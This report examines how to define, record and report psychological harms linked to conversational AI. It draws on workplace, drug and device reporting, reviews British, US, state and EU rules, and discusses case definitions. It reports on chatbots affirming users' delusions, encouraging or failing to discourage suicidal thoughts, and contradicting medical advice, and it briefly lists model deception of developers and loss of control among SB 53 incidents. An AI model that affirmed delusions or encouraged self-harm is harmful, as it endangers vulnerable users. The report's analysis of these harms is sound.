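# Deciding what counts as a reportable psychological harm from conversational AI

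## What has to be decided, and where the methods come from

Conversational AI is software that talks with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini discuss almost any subject. Companion products such as Replika and Character.AI give the user a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to, and therapy apps such as Elomia offer help with mental health. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) divides the field this way, though these categories describe how companies sell chatbots better than how people use them. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and consumers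 have come to use the general-purpose assistants as health tools by default. A chatbot's operator is the company that offers it to the public.

Users, relatives and clinicians have linked chatbots to several kinds of psychological harm. Delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, have had the most attention. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes three recurring themes in the known cases: users believe that they have had a spiritual awakening or found a hidden truth about reality, that the chatbot is conscious or godlike, or that it returns their love. Most of these cases began with everyday use and developed gradually as the chatbot affirmed a series of unusual ideas. The paper also cites media reports of people who attempted suicide or died by it after apparent encouragement from a chatbot, and early signs in health records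 that chatbot use may have worsened eating disorders and other existing illnesses. Wrongful-death lawsuits allege that operators lacked adequate safeguards. People also describe becoming dependent on a chatbot and isolated from family and friends. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) reports such isolation in more than half of the 185 accounts it analysed.

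Many of the harms are milder. Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 Americans with experience of mental illness and sorted what they described into 21 kinds of negative psychological impact. In about half of the 290 usable accounts, the experience interfered with daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of them and up to a year or more in 8%. The survey included only people who had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so it shows the range of harms but not how common they are.

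Nobody knows how often conversational AI causes psychological harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that the first figure does not separate delusions tied to the chatbot from psychosis with other causes. In a group of 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any week even if chatbots did not exist.

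### Four decisions

Someone therefore has to pick out the events worth writing down. A reporting rule does this by settling four matters:

1. Did an adverse event, an unwanted change in the user's health, occur during or after use of the chatbot?
2. Was the event serious enough? The least serious harm that the rule covers is its severity threshold.
3. Was the event linked closely enough to the chatbot?
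4. If nobody knows of any harm, was the chatbot's failure a near miss that deserves a record anyway?

The first three decisions are based on a sequence of questions from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. An employer must ask, in order, whether the employee had an injury or illness, whether it was work-related, whether it was a new case, and whether it met the recording criteria. The employer logs it only if all four answers are yes. OSHA puts the link to work before severity. For chatbots, the reverse order is more practical because an operator will often learn that a user is in hospital long before anyone can say why. The question about new cases belongs with the first decision because people with psychosis or depression can relapse, and the rules need to define when a relapse counts as a second event.

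OSHA's sequence stops if nobody was hurt, so it doesn't help with near misses. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) urges companies to share borderline events, meaning worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm, with outside researchers and health authorities, because these events could reveal risk factors and early warning signs.

### Events and reactions, records and reports

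Drug regulators distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard in effect since March 2026, defines an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" in a patient exposed to a medicine, whatever the cause. An adverse reaction is an event that someone suspects the medicine caused, where a causal link is at least "a reasonable possibility". If the same terms are applied to chatbots, a delusion that develops during a month of heavy use is an adverse event from the start, but an adverse reaction only once there is reason to suspect the chatbot. Spontaneous reports, which patients, relatives and clinicians send in unsolicited, count as reports of reactions even if the sender says nothing about cause, because reporting an event is taken to imply suspicion.

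The distinction lets an operator log an event before anyone has explained it. Psychiatrists have run into the same problem with the popular label "AI psychosis", which implies an unproven causal claim. Au Yeung and colleagues instead write "AI-associated psychosis", which describes the event without saying whether AI caused it. Terms borrowed from hospital practice need care, though, because the glossary of the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines an adverse event as an incident that results in *preventable* harm. An operator that adopted this definition would have to decide whether it could have prevented a user's breakdown before logging it.

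Recording and reporting are also separate duties. Operators keep recordable events in their own log, but must send reportable events to an outside authority, singly or in a summary. In American workplaces, the two duties do not always fall on the same employers. Many employers with more than ten employees must keep a log, but OSHA states that all employers must notify it within 8 hours of a work-related death and within 24 hours of an in-patient hospitalisation, an amputation or the loss of an eye. In Safety+Health's *Injury and illness recordkeeping*, a safety consultant says people wrongly assume that an exemption from keeping the log also exempts them from reporting.

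Medical device makers draw a similar distinction between complaints and reportable events. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains that they must keep a file of complaints, which covers any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is deficient, and must evaluate each complaint to see whether it describes a reportable event. A chatbot operator's closest equivalent to this file is its customer support inbox.

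### Three systems to borrow from

The American workplace log is a counting system that employers fill in themselves. They keep it for five years and post a summary for staff from February to April, and some also send their data to the regulator every year. OSHA (2016) uses the figures to choose which workplaces to inspect, develop standards and decide which industries are safe enough to exempt. It requires uniform records because the statistics are useless without them. This system is weaker for chatbots because the operator would keep the records and may hear nothing after a user closes the app, whereas an employer usually knows when a worker breaks an arm on the premises.

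Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, looks for harms that nobody has yet noticed. The international system followed the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. In 1968, WHO began a three-year pilot to detect early signs of harm from medicines already on sale, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018). The system's main aim is to find the earliest possible signals (Lindquist, 2008, *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System*). WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* explains that clinical trials miss some harms because they follow fairly few, selected people for a short time. Some side effects appear only after long use by people who have other illnesses. Countries pool their reports because a pattern may not show in one country's data alone. Clinicians, patients, relatives and friends can send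 reports to the regulator or the company. If a reaction is serious and missing from the product's label, the company must generally pass the report on within 15 days.

Medical device reporting also covers failures of the product itself. A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that a device has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Importers have their own reporting duties, and hospitals and nursing homes must report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. Patients and clinicians may report voluntarily. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* puts the total at over two million reports a year. OpenAI's two weekly estimates add up to 1.76 million people if the groups do not overlap, so an operator that had to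 report every user with such signs could file nearly as many reports in one week as the FDA receives about devices in a year.

Most proposals for reporting chatbot harms start from drug safety. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, consumers and family members could report adverse events, as they do for drugs. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that regulators such as Britain's medicines agency could log AI-related mental health harms in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues consider the current AI-specific reporting duties narrow and fragmented.

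### How the purpose sets the threshold

Any threshold includes some events that the chatbot had nothing to do with and excludes some that it helped to cause. Epidemiologists measure these two errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches, and positive predictive value is the share of its reports that are true cases.

Suppose that 1,000 users suffer a serious psychological event in some year, and that the chatbot contributed to 100 of those events. A rule that asks for a report whenever anyone suspects the chatbot might bring in 690 reports, 90 of them true. It would catch 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity), but only 13% of its reports would be true (its predictive value). A rule that waits for a clinician to judge the chatbot the probable cause might bring in 40 reports, 30 of them true, for a sensitivity of 30% and a predictive value of 75%. Nobody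 can calculate these figures for real chatbots, because nobody knows the true number of cases. In its surveillance guidelines, the CDC, the US public health agency, ties the choice to the purpose of the surveillance. Higher sensitivity gives a better chance of identifying outbreaks, and higher predictive value helps officials focus their resources.

Early warning needs the loose rule. Drug regulators accept a report that has an event or other relevant observation, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter, without requiring proof that the product was responsible. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed pattern leaves other users exposed to the same fault. But many reports together can take more time than reviewers have. According to WHO, hospital reporting has disappointed partly because the volume of reports is too large to investigate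 properly, and an operator with hundreds of millions of users could overwhelm its reviewers much faster than a hospital could.

Comparisons between products or years need consistent counting more than a low threshold for what counts as harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how many people use the system, how often it harms them, and how readily anyone reports the harm. ChatGPT accounted for 70% of the bad experiences in Chandra and colleagues' survey, but that may reflect only its popularity. Publicity from a lawsuit or news story also prompts people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

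The unit of counting matters just as much. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They also estimated how many conversations the entries represented, and that number rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an increase of at least 5,000-fold. Six of the twelve entries for 2025 concerned individual people and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated conversations must come from the other three, which were composite accounts. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

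Assigning blame requires proof about one person's case, and none of the three borrowed systems provides it. OSHA's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* states in an opening note that an entry does not mean the employer or employee was at fault. The FDA likewise warns that a device report is not itself evidence that the device caused the event. WHO keeps blame out of hospital reporting because nurses and doctors who fear punishment will not admit mistakes, which leaves the next patient exposed to the same danger. This argument applies only partly to conversational AI, because it concerns individual staff, while an operator is a company that may have profited from the fault. Promising the operator immunity could protect the party that families want to hold accountable.

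Campaigners nonetheless tend to pursue several aims at once. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), an admittedly anecdotal catalogue of harms, calls for public reporting of all adverse effects and expresses the hope that public shaming and the fear of class actions will force companies to correct themselves. These aims conflict, because an operator that expects its log entries to be used against it in court has an incentive to log as little as the rule allows.

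In an invented case, a woman of 34 who had one manic episode in her twenties talks to a general-purpose AI assistant every night for six weeks. She comes to believe that it is conscious and has chosen her to reveal this, and she almost stops sleeping. A doctor treats her without admitting her to hospital. Her brother writes to the operator that the chatbot did this to her.

The letter is enough for early warning. It has an event, a product, a patient and a reporter, and it even counts as a suspected reaction under the drug rules. It can be used to compare products only if every operator counts episodes treated outside hospital. If a rival records only admissions, the woman's operator looks more dangerous because it kept better records. The letter is not yet enough to assign blame, because her earlier illness could explain the episode and the lost sleep could be a cause or a symptom of it.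 To show that the operator was at fault, the family would need the conversations, her medical history and a clinician willing to say what difference the chatbot made.

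## Finding out which reporting rules already apply

Whether the operator must pass on the brother's letter depends on how the law classifies its chatbot. The United States, Britain and the European Union have reporting rules for certain products, but none of them requires every operator to report psychological harm. An operator therefore has to check whether its chatbot is a medical device, a companion chatbot under a US state law, or a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act. It also has to check whether the underlying model counts as a frontier model, meaning one of the largest general-purpose models. One product can fall into several of these categories.

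### Products with a medical purpose

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for. In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators infer that intention from the labelling, instructions and advertising. US law also covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. An app sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while a nearly identical app sold for companionship may not be. The FDA also doesn't enforce device rules for low-risk products sold only for general wellness, such as help managing stress.

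Most general-purpose assistants fall outside the medical device rules for this reason. Their operators offer them for writing, programming and answering questions, and usually warn users not to rely on them for medical care. Many people use them for emotional support anyway, but a user's purpose does not make a product a medical device. An operator could bring its assistant under the rules by advertising it as a treatment aid for anxiety disorders or depression.

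British medical device rules come closest to covering psychological harms from conversational AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them, and stronger requirements for monitoring devices already on sale took effect on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, which are roughly those where something went wrong, the device may have contributed, and the event led or might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

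Software seldom injures anyone directly. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* says that the most probable outcome is indirect harm, which happens when a patient or clinician acts, or fails to act, on the software's output. Its examples of incidents that may be reportable include:

- a chatbot that "hallucinates", or makes things up, and gives a user unhelpful, inaccurate or inadequate advice
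- a mental health tool that fails to alert a clinician when the user's condition reaches a preset threshold
- a triage tool that recommends low-intensity talking therapy for anxiety because an error kept it from detecting severe symptoms
- a virtual reality headset that malfunctions and keeps the user in a highly distressing scene, causing psychological harm

The last example shows that psychological harm can count without physical injury. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes therapy chatbots that might give dangerous responses, "such as enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions". These are illustrations, and a real event, such as a therapy chatbot giving bad advice, is reportable only if it meets the legal test for a serious incident.

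Once a product counts as a medical device, a disclaimer does not excuse its maker from reporting. The MHRA's examples of reportable incidents include a missed diagnosis after someone used a triage tool against its disclaimer. A similar disclaimer on a general-purpose assistant, however, helps keep it out of device law. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to monitor social media and app stores for customer feedback, so the maker of a therapy chatbot cannot just wait for relatives to report problems.

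How well this works for mental health products is uncertain. The MHRA cites a 2023 review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health tools reported adverse events in their main results paper. Methods for judging whether an event was serious or related to the product also differed between trials. If researchers who were following a known group of patients often left out adverse events, a company with anonymous customers will probably do worse.

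American device rules give manufacturers longer. Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions to the FDA, or 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A serious injury is one that is life-threatening, permanently impairs a body function, permanently damages the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. This definition does not mention mental health, and it fits a life-threatening suicide attempt much better than a delusion that lasts six weeks and then fades. The FDA has approved no chatbot for a mental disorder, so few chatbots, if any, fall under these duties in practice.

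### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster than the federal government to regulate chatbots. Legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

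All twelve laws require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and referring that person to a hotline or similar service. Several of the laws also require the protocol to cover severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A protocol only governs how the operator responds to a user, and doesn't inform anyone outside the company about what happened to that user.

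At least five of the twelve states also require operators to disclose figures. In all five, the main figure is the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services. California, Colorado and Hawaii require an annual report to a state agency, while Oregon and Washington require operators to publish the figures. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* describes the publication requirement as a deliberate change from California's model.

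California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) was the first law of this kind. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), but operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention only from July 1, 2027, and every year after that. Each report contains the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. The office posts data from the reports online.

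The report "shall include only" these items, and no personal information about users. An operator that knew of deaths or hospital admissions among its users could not include them. The bill does not expressly limit the count of referrals to users in California, so one company might count referrals worldwide and another only local ones. The Hawaii Legislature copied this closed list in its *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), which requires annual reports to the health department's behavioral health administration from January 1, 2028.

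The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post their referral count and protocol on a public website by December 31 each year. Washington also requires operators to publish the previous year's count, and their protocols must treat eating disorders as a form of self-harm, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

Individual cases are more likely to become known through the courts. In California and Oregon, people injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Hawaii's law creates no such right, so a family there gets no incident report and no new ground for a lawsuit.

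#### Does a general-purpose assistant count as a companion?

Whether a law covers a general-purpose assistant depends on its wording. California's law covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Many general-purpose assistants could fit this description because it concerns what the system can do, not what the company intended. The law exempts bots used "only" for customer service, business operations, productivity and a few similar purposes. An assistant that both drafts emails and discusses a user's divorce is hard to fit into that exemption, but its operator could still argue that it is not a companion.

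Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship or companionship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics *and* keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Hawaii's definition has the same three parts. An assistant that remembers its users but rarely raises emotional topics unprompted may fall outside both laws, even if a user regards it as a partner.

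Colorado's law avoids most of this difficulty. According to Tobey and colleagues, it is one of five laws that cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth reads it as aimed at general-purpose consumer services. Of the five state laws known to require reporting, Colorado's therefore most clearly covers products such as ChatGPT.

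#### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado also requires the most information. Its statute requires an annual report to the attorney general, including any further metrics the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether an operator's safeguards work. The statute gives no details, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* acknowledges, so on August 11, 2026, the office proposed rules to supply them.

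The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an operator to report its total number of conversations, its number of crisis referrals, and the share of those referrals that concerned users who actually showed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm, as judged by a scientifically validated method. This share, called "referral accuracy", is the positive predictive value of the operator's detection system. If a company made 20,000 referrals in 10 million conversations with an accuracy of 80%, readers could calculate that 16,000 referrals were warranted, but not how many users in danger received no referral.

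The draft does ask operators to describe how they find and measure such failures, and which metrics they use. If the state demanded the underlying records, the operator would have to produce them within 30 days. These provisions would make Colorado's report much easier to check than California's bare count, though referrals may not measure safety at all.

The draft's closest equivalent to an incident log covers sexual content. Operators would have to count complaints that a minor had seen sexually explicit output or had an explicit interaction with the chatbot, and report how many they confirmed and how long they took to resolve them. The draft does not require a similar count of complaints about suicide attempts, delusions or dependence. The state could extend this method of counting and resolving complaints to psychological harm.

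The August draft's timetable is flawed because the first report is due by July 1, 2027, but must cover the whole of that year. Resources are another concern. In its *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the Department of Law to collect, review and publish the reports without additional money or staff.

Colorado issued a revised draft of its rules on October 6 and still had not finalized them when it held a public hearing on October 26. The revision kept the start date of January 1, 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before having to comply. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed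 out that this promise does not bind later enforcement.

#### California's laws of September 2026

California has since added to its rules for children. Lecher (2026) reported on September 10, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a package of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists documented risk assessments, age checks, a published child safety policy, restrictions on advertising and data, and default settings that only a parent can change. None of these duties requires an operator to report what happened to a particular child. A risk assessment covers harms that might happen, so an operator could complete one without disclosing harms that have already happened.

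An earlier draft of SB 1119, a California bill on children and companion chatbots from the same session, came closer to incident reporting. It required the attorney general to set up a public mechanism for consumers to submit complaints about the chatbots, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Those complaints would reach a public authority without first going through the operator, which none of the annual referral counts allow.

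### High-risk systems and frontier models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines harm broadly but applies its main reporting duty to a limited set of products. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death, "serious harm to a person's health", serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not specify whether health includes mental health, but the Act's introductory recitals list psychological harm among the harms that AI may cause, so it would be hard to defend a reading that excluded a severe psychotic episode.

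Article 73 then requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

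Most chatbots, however, are not high-risk systems. The Act counts AI as high-risk if it has certain listed uses, such as grading students, screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits, or if it is in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Conversation and companionship are not listed uses. A therapy chatbot may qualify as a medical device, but for such devices Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to health to the EU's device rules. Article 73's health provision would therefore apply to a chatbot mainly if it had one of the listed uses, such as interviewing job applicants.

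Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect an ordinary assistant or companion, which belongs to neither group.

General-purpose assistants come under a different part of the AI Act, Article 55, which applies to companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. These companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025,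 sets out how developers can comply. Unlike the Act, the code explicitly mentions mental health. Its signatories agree to send a first report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved in serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical", and within 10 days if a person died.

On paper, this is the strongest existing duty to report psychological harm from a general-purpose chatbot. But the code gives no examples of when mental harm becomes serious, so companies can set different thresholds. The duty also falls on the model's developer, while the company that hears from a distressed user may be the maker of a small companion app that pays to use the model. The developer can report the harm only if that company passes the complaint on.

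California and New York also regulate developers of the largest models, but with a different kind of harm in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Such an incident must involve one of the following:

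- theft of or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by the model against its own developer that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Delusions don't meet this definition because they are not bodily injuries. Suicides probably wouldn't meet it either. If a chatbot encouraged sixty people to kill themselves, it would have done so in sixty separate conversations rather than a single incident, and an ordinary conversation is not what the law means by loss of control. Members of the public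 can also report critical safety incidents under SB 53, but the same definition applies to their reports.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but the law still covers catastrophes rather than harm to individual users.

### The rules side by side

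| Rule | What brings a product in | Who reports to whom | Timing | Is psychological harm covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British device rules | Maker intends a medical purpose | Manufacturer to the MHRA | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes, if serious; examples mention delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| US device rules | Maker intends a medical purpose | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Not named; must fit the definition of serious injury |
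| California SB 243 | "Capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Operator to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | Only as a count of crisis referrals |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | "Simulates human conversation and interaction" | Operator to the attorney general | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | Crisis referrals; draft rules add their accuracy and the total number of conversations |
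| Hawaii SB 3001 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Operator to the health department | Yearly from January 1, 2028 | Only as a count of crisis referrals |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Operator to the public, online | By December 31 each year | Only as a count of crisis referrals |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbot | Operator to the public, online | Yearly count, under a law that starts in 2027 | Only as a count of crisis referrals |
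| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk use or regulated product | Provider to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death | "Serious harm to a person's health"; mental health not named |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Model developer to the AI Office | Under the code, 15 days; 10 for a death | Yes; the code names mental health |
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Model developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
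| New York RAISE Act | Very large frontier model | Model developer to the state | 72 hours | No |

The woman in the invented case used a general-purpose assistant with no stated medical purpose, so device rules in Britain and the United States would not require the operator to report her brother's letter. If she lived in Colorado, the state's law would probably cover the assistant, but the operator would include her in its referral count only if it had referred her to a crisis service. It might not have done so, because someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen her for a mission may never mention suicide or self-harm.

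In France, the letter might start a 15-day reporting period if the operator had developed the model itself and signed the code of practice. The operator would then have to decide whether a manic episode treated by a doctor outside hospital was serious harm to her mental health.

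## Establishing that a psychological event has occurred

Before the operator can judge how serious the woman's episode was, it has to decide whether her brother's letter describes an illness. A written case definition makes this decision repeatable by listing the criteria, such as symptoms and dates, that a person must meet to count as a case. Epidemiologists often add levels such as suspected, probable and confirmed, so that they can count a report with little evidence without treating it as a diagnosis.

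A delusion needs a case definition more than a broken wrist does because no test can show it the way an X-ray shows a fracture. A psychiatrist has to judge how firmly someone holds a belief, whether contrary evidence weakens it, and whether it is normal in that person's culture. In a July 2026 YouGov poll that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems are already conscious. A definition that treated this belief alone as a delusion would count tens of millions of people as psychiatric cases.

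The start of an episode is also hard to date because, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A definition therefore needs a rule for dating the start, such as using the first day someone other than the user noticed a change.

As of August 2026, psychiatrists had not agreed on a definition of chatbot-related cases. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest a Delphi process, in which a panel votes anonymously in several rounds until its members largely agree. Their panel would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such an episode.

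### Users, relatives, clinicians and chat logs

Users know what they believed and what they wanted from the chatbot, but people in the middle of a delusion often can't recognise it as one. Relatives notice lost sleep, withdrawal and strange talk, though they may never have read the conversations. Clinicians can diagnose an illness and ask about drugs and earlier episodes. Chat logs preserve the exact words on both sides, but they don't show whether the user had been sleeping, had taken a drug or meant what they typed. The logs are also often very long, and the 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* supplied about 391,000 messages.

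Occasionally all of this evidence survives. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. At the hospital she also had a low fever and a fast pulse, and her doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness, whereas someone with only the chat log might have blamed the chatbot at once.

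Drugs can be just as easy to miss. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. He was diagnosed with a manic episode brought on by a substance, but someone reading the chat log might never have learned about the substance.

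Clinical records have a different weakness, because they mention chatbots only if a clinician thought to write about them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words related to AI. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described contact with AI or a belief about it. According to the notes, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. An operator or regulator that counted all 73 as cases of harm from a chatbot would therefore have been wrong about 45 of them.

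According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, Danish researchers used a similar method, searching more than ten million notes from nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Neither search could find patients whom nobody had asked about chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who mention a chatbot sometimes withhold what they told it.

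Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take a "technological history", much as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. Clinicians would ask which chatbots the patient uses and at what hours, whether the patient has named the chatbot or fallen in love with it, whether its answers have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. They would also ask permission to read the transcripts. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

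### What a report must contain

Drug regulators wrote their four minimum elements (an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a product and an event) for patients whom a doctor or pharmacist usually knows by name, while a chatbot's operator may know only an email address. But "identifiable" is a weaker requirement than it sounds. It only has to show that a particular, real person exists, and for a patient, initials, an age or a sex will do. The four elements could be adapted to chatbots as follows:

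- **Reporter:** anyone the operator can write back to, including the user. An email address or a reply inside the app is enough.
- **Patient:** one particular person, whether the report gives a name, an age, a relationship such as "my sister" or a coded account number. "People on this forum are losing their minds" doesn't qualify.
- **Product:** the chatbot, with the dates of use and if possible the model version, because operators often replace the model without renaming the product. Even with full chat logs, researchers could not identify the model that nine of the 19 users had talked to.
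- **Event:** a change in someone's mental state or behaviour, in the reporter's own words. "Your chatbot is dangerous" is a complaint without an event.

A coded account number also helps the operator notice when two reports, such as one from a woman's brother and one from her doctor, are about the same person. Without the number, the operator might count her twice.

An automated alert that a conversation contains signs of mania does not meet this minimum. It identifies a product and a user account, but nobody has reported anything, and the event is only a guess. Operators could store such alerts separately and use them to look for patterns or to add detail when a report arrives.

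### How well trained readers agree

Many reports will be short, written months later and impossible to check. Morrin and colleagues at King's College London show how much trained readers can learn from such reports. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website. It removed identifying details and passed the accounts to the researchers. The team discarded 52 of the 237 responses because they were empty, lacked enough detail or were duplicates. That left 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners.

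Two raters with clinical experience read each account. They marked each feature, such as delusions or a hospital admission, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The study, published in September 2026, does not show how common such harms are or whether chatbots caused them. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report a harm they already linked to a chatbot, and the researchers could not verify any diagnosis.

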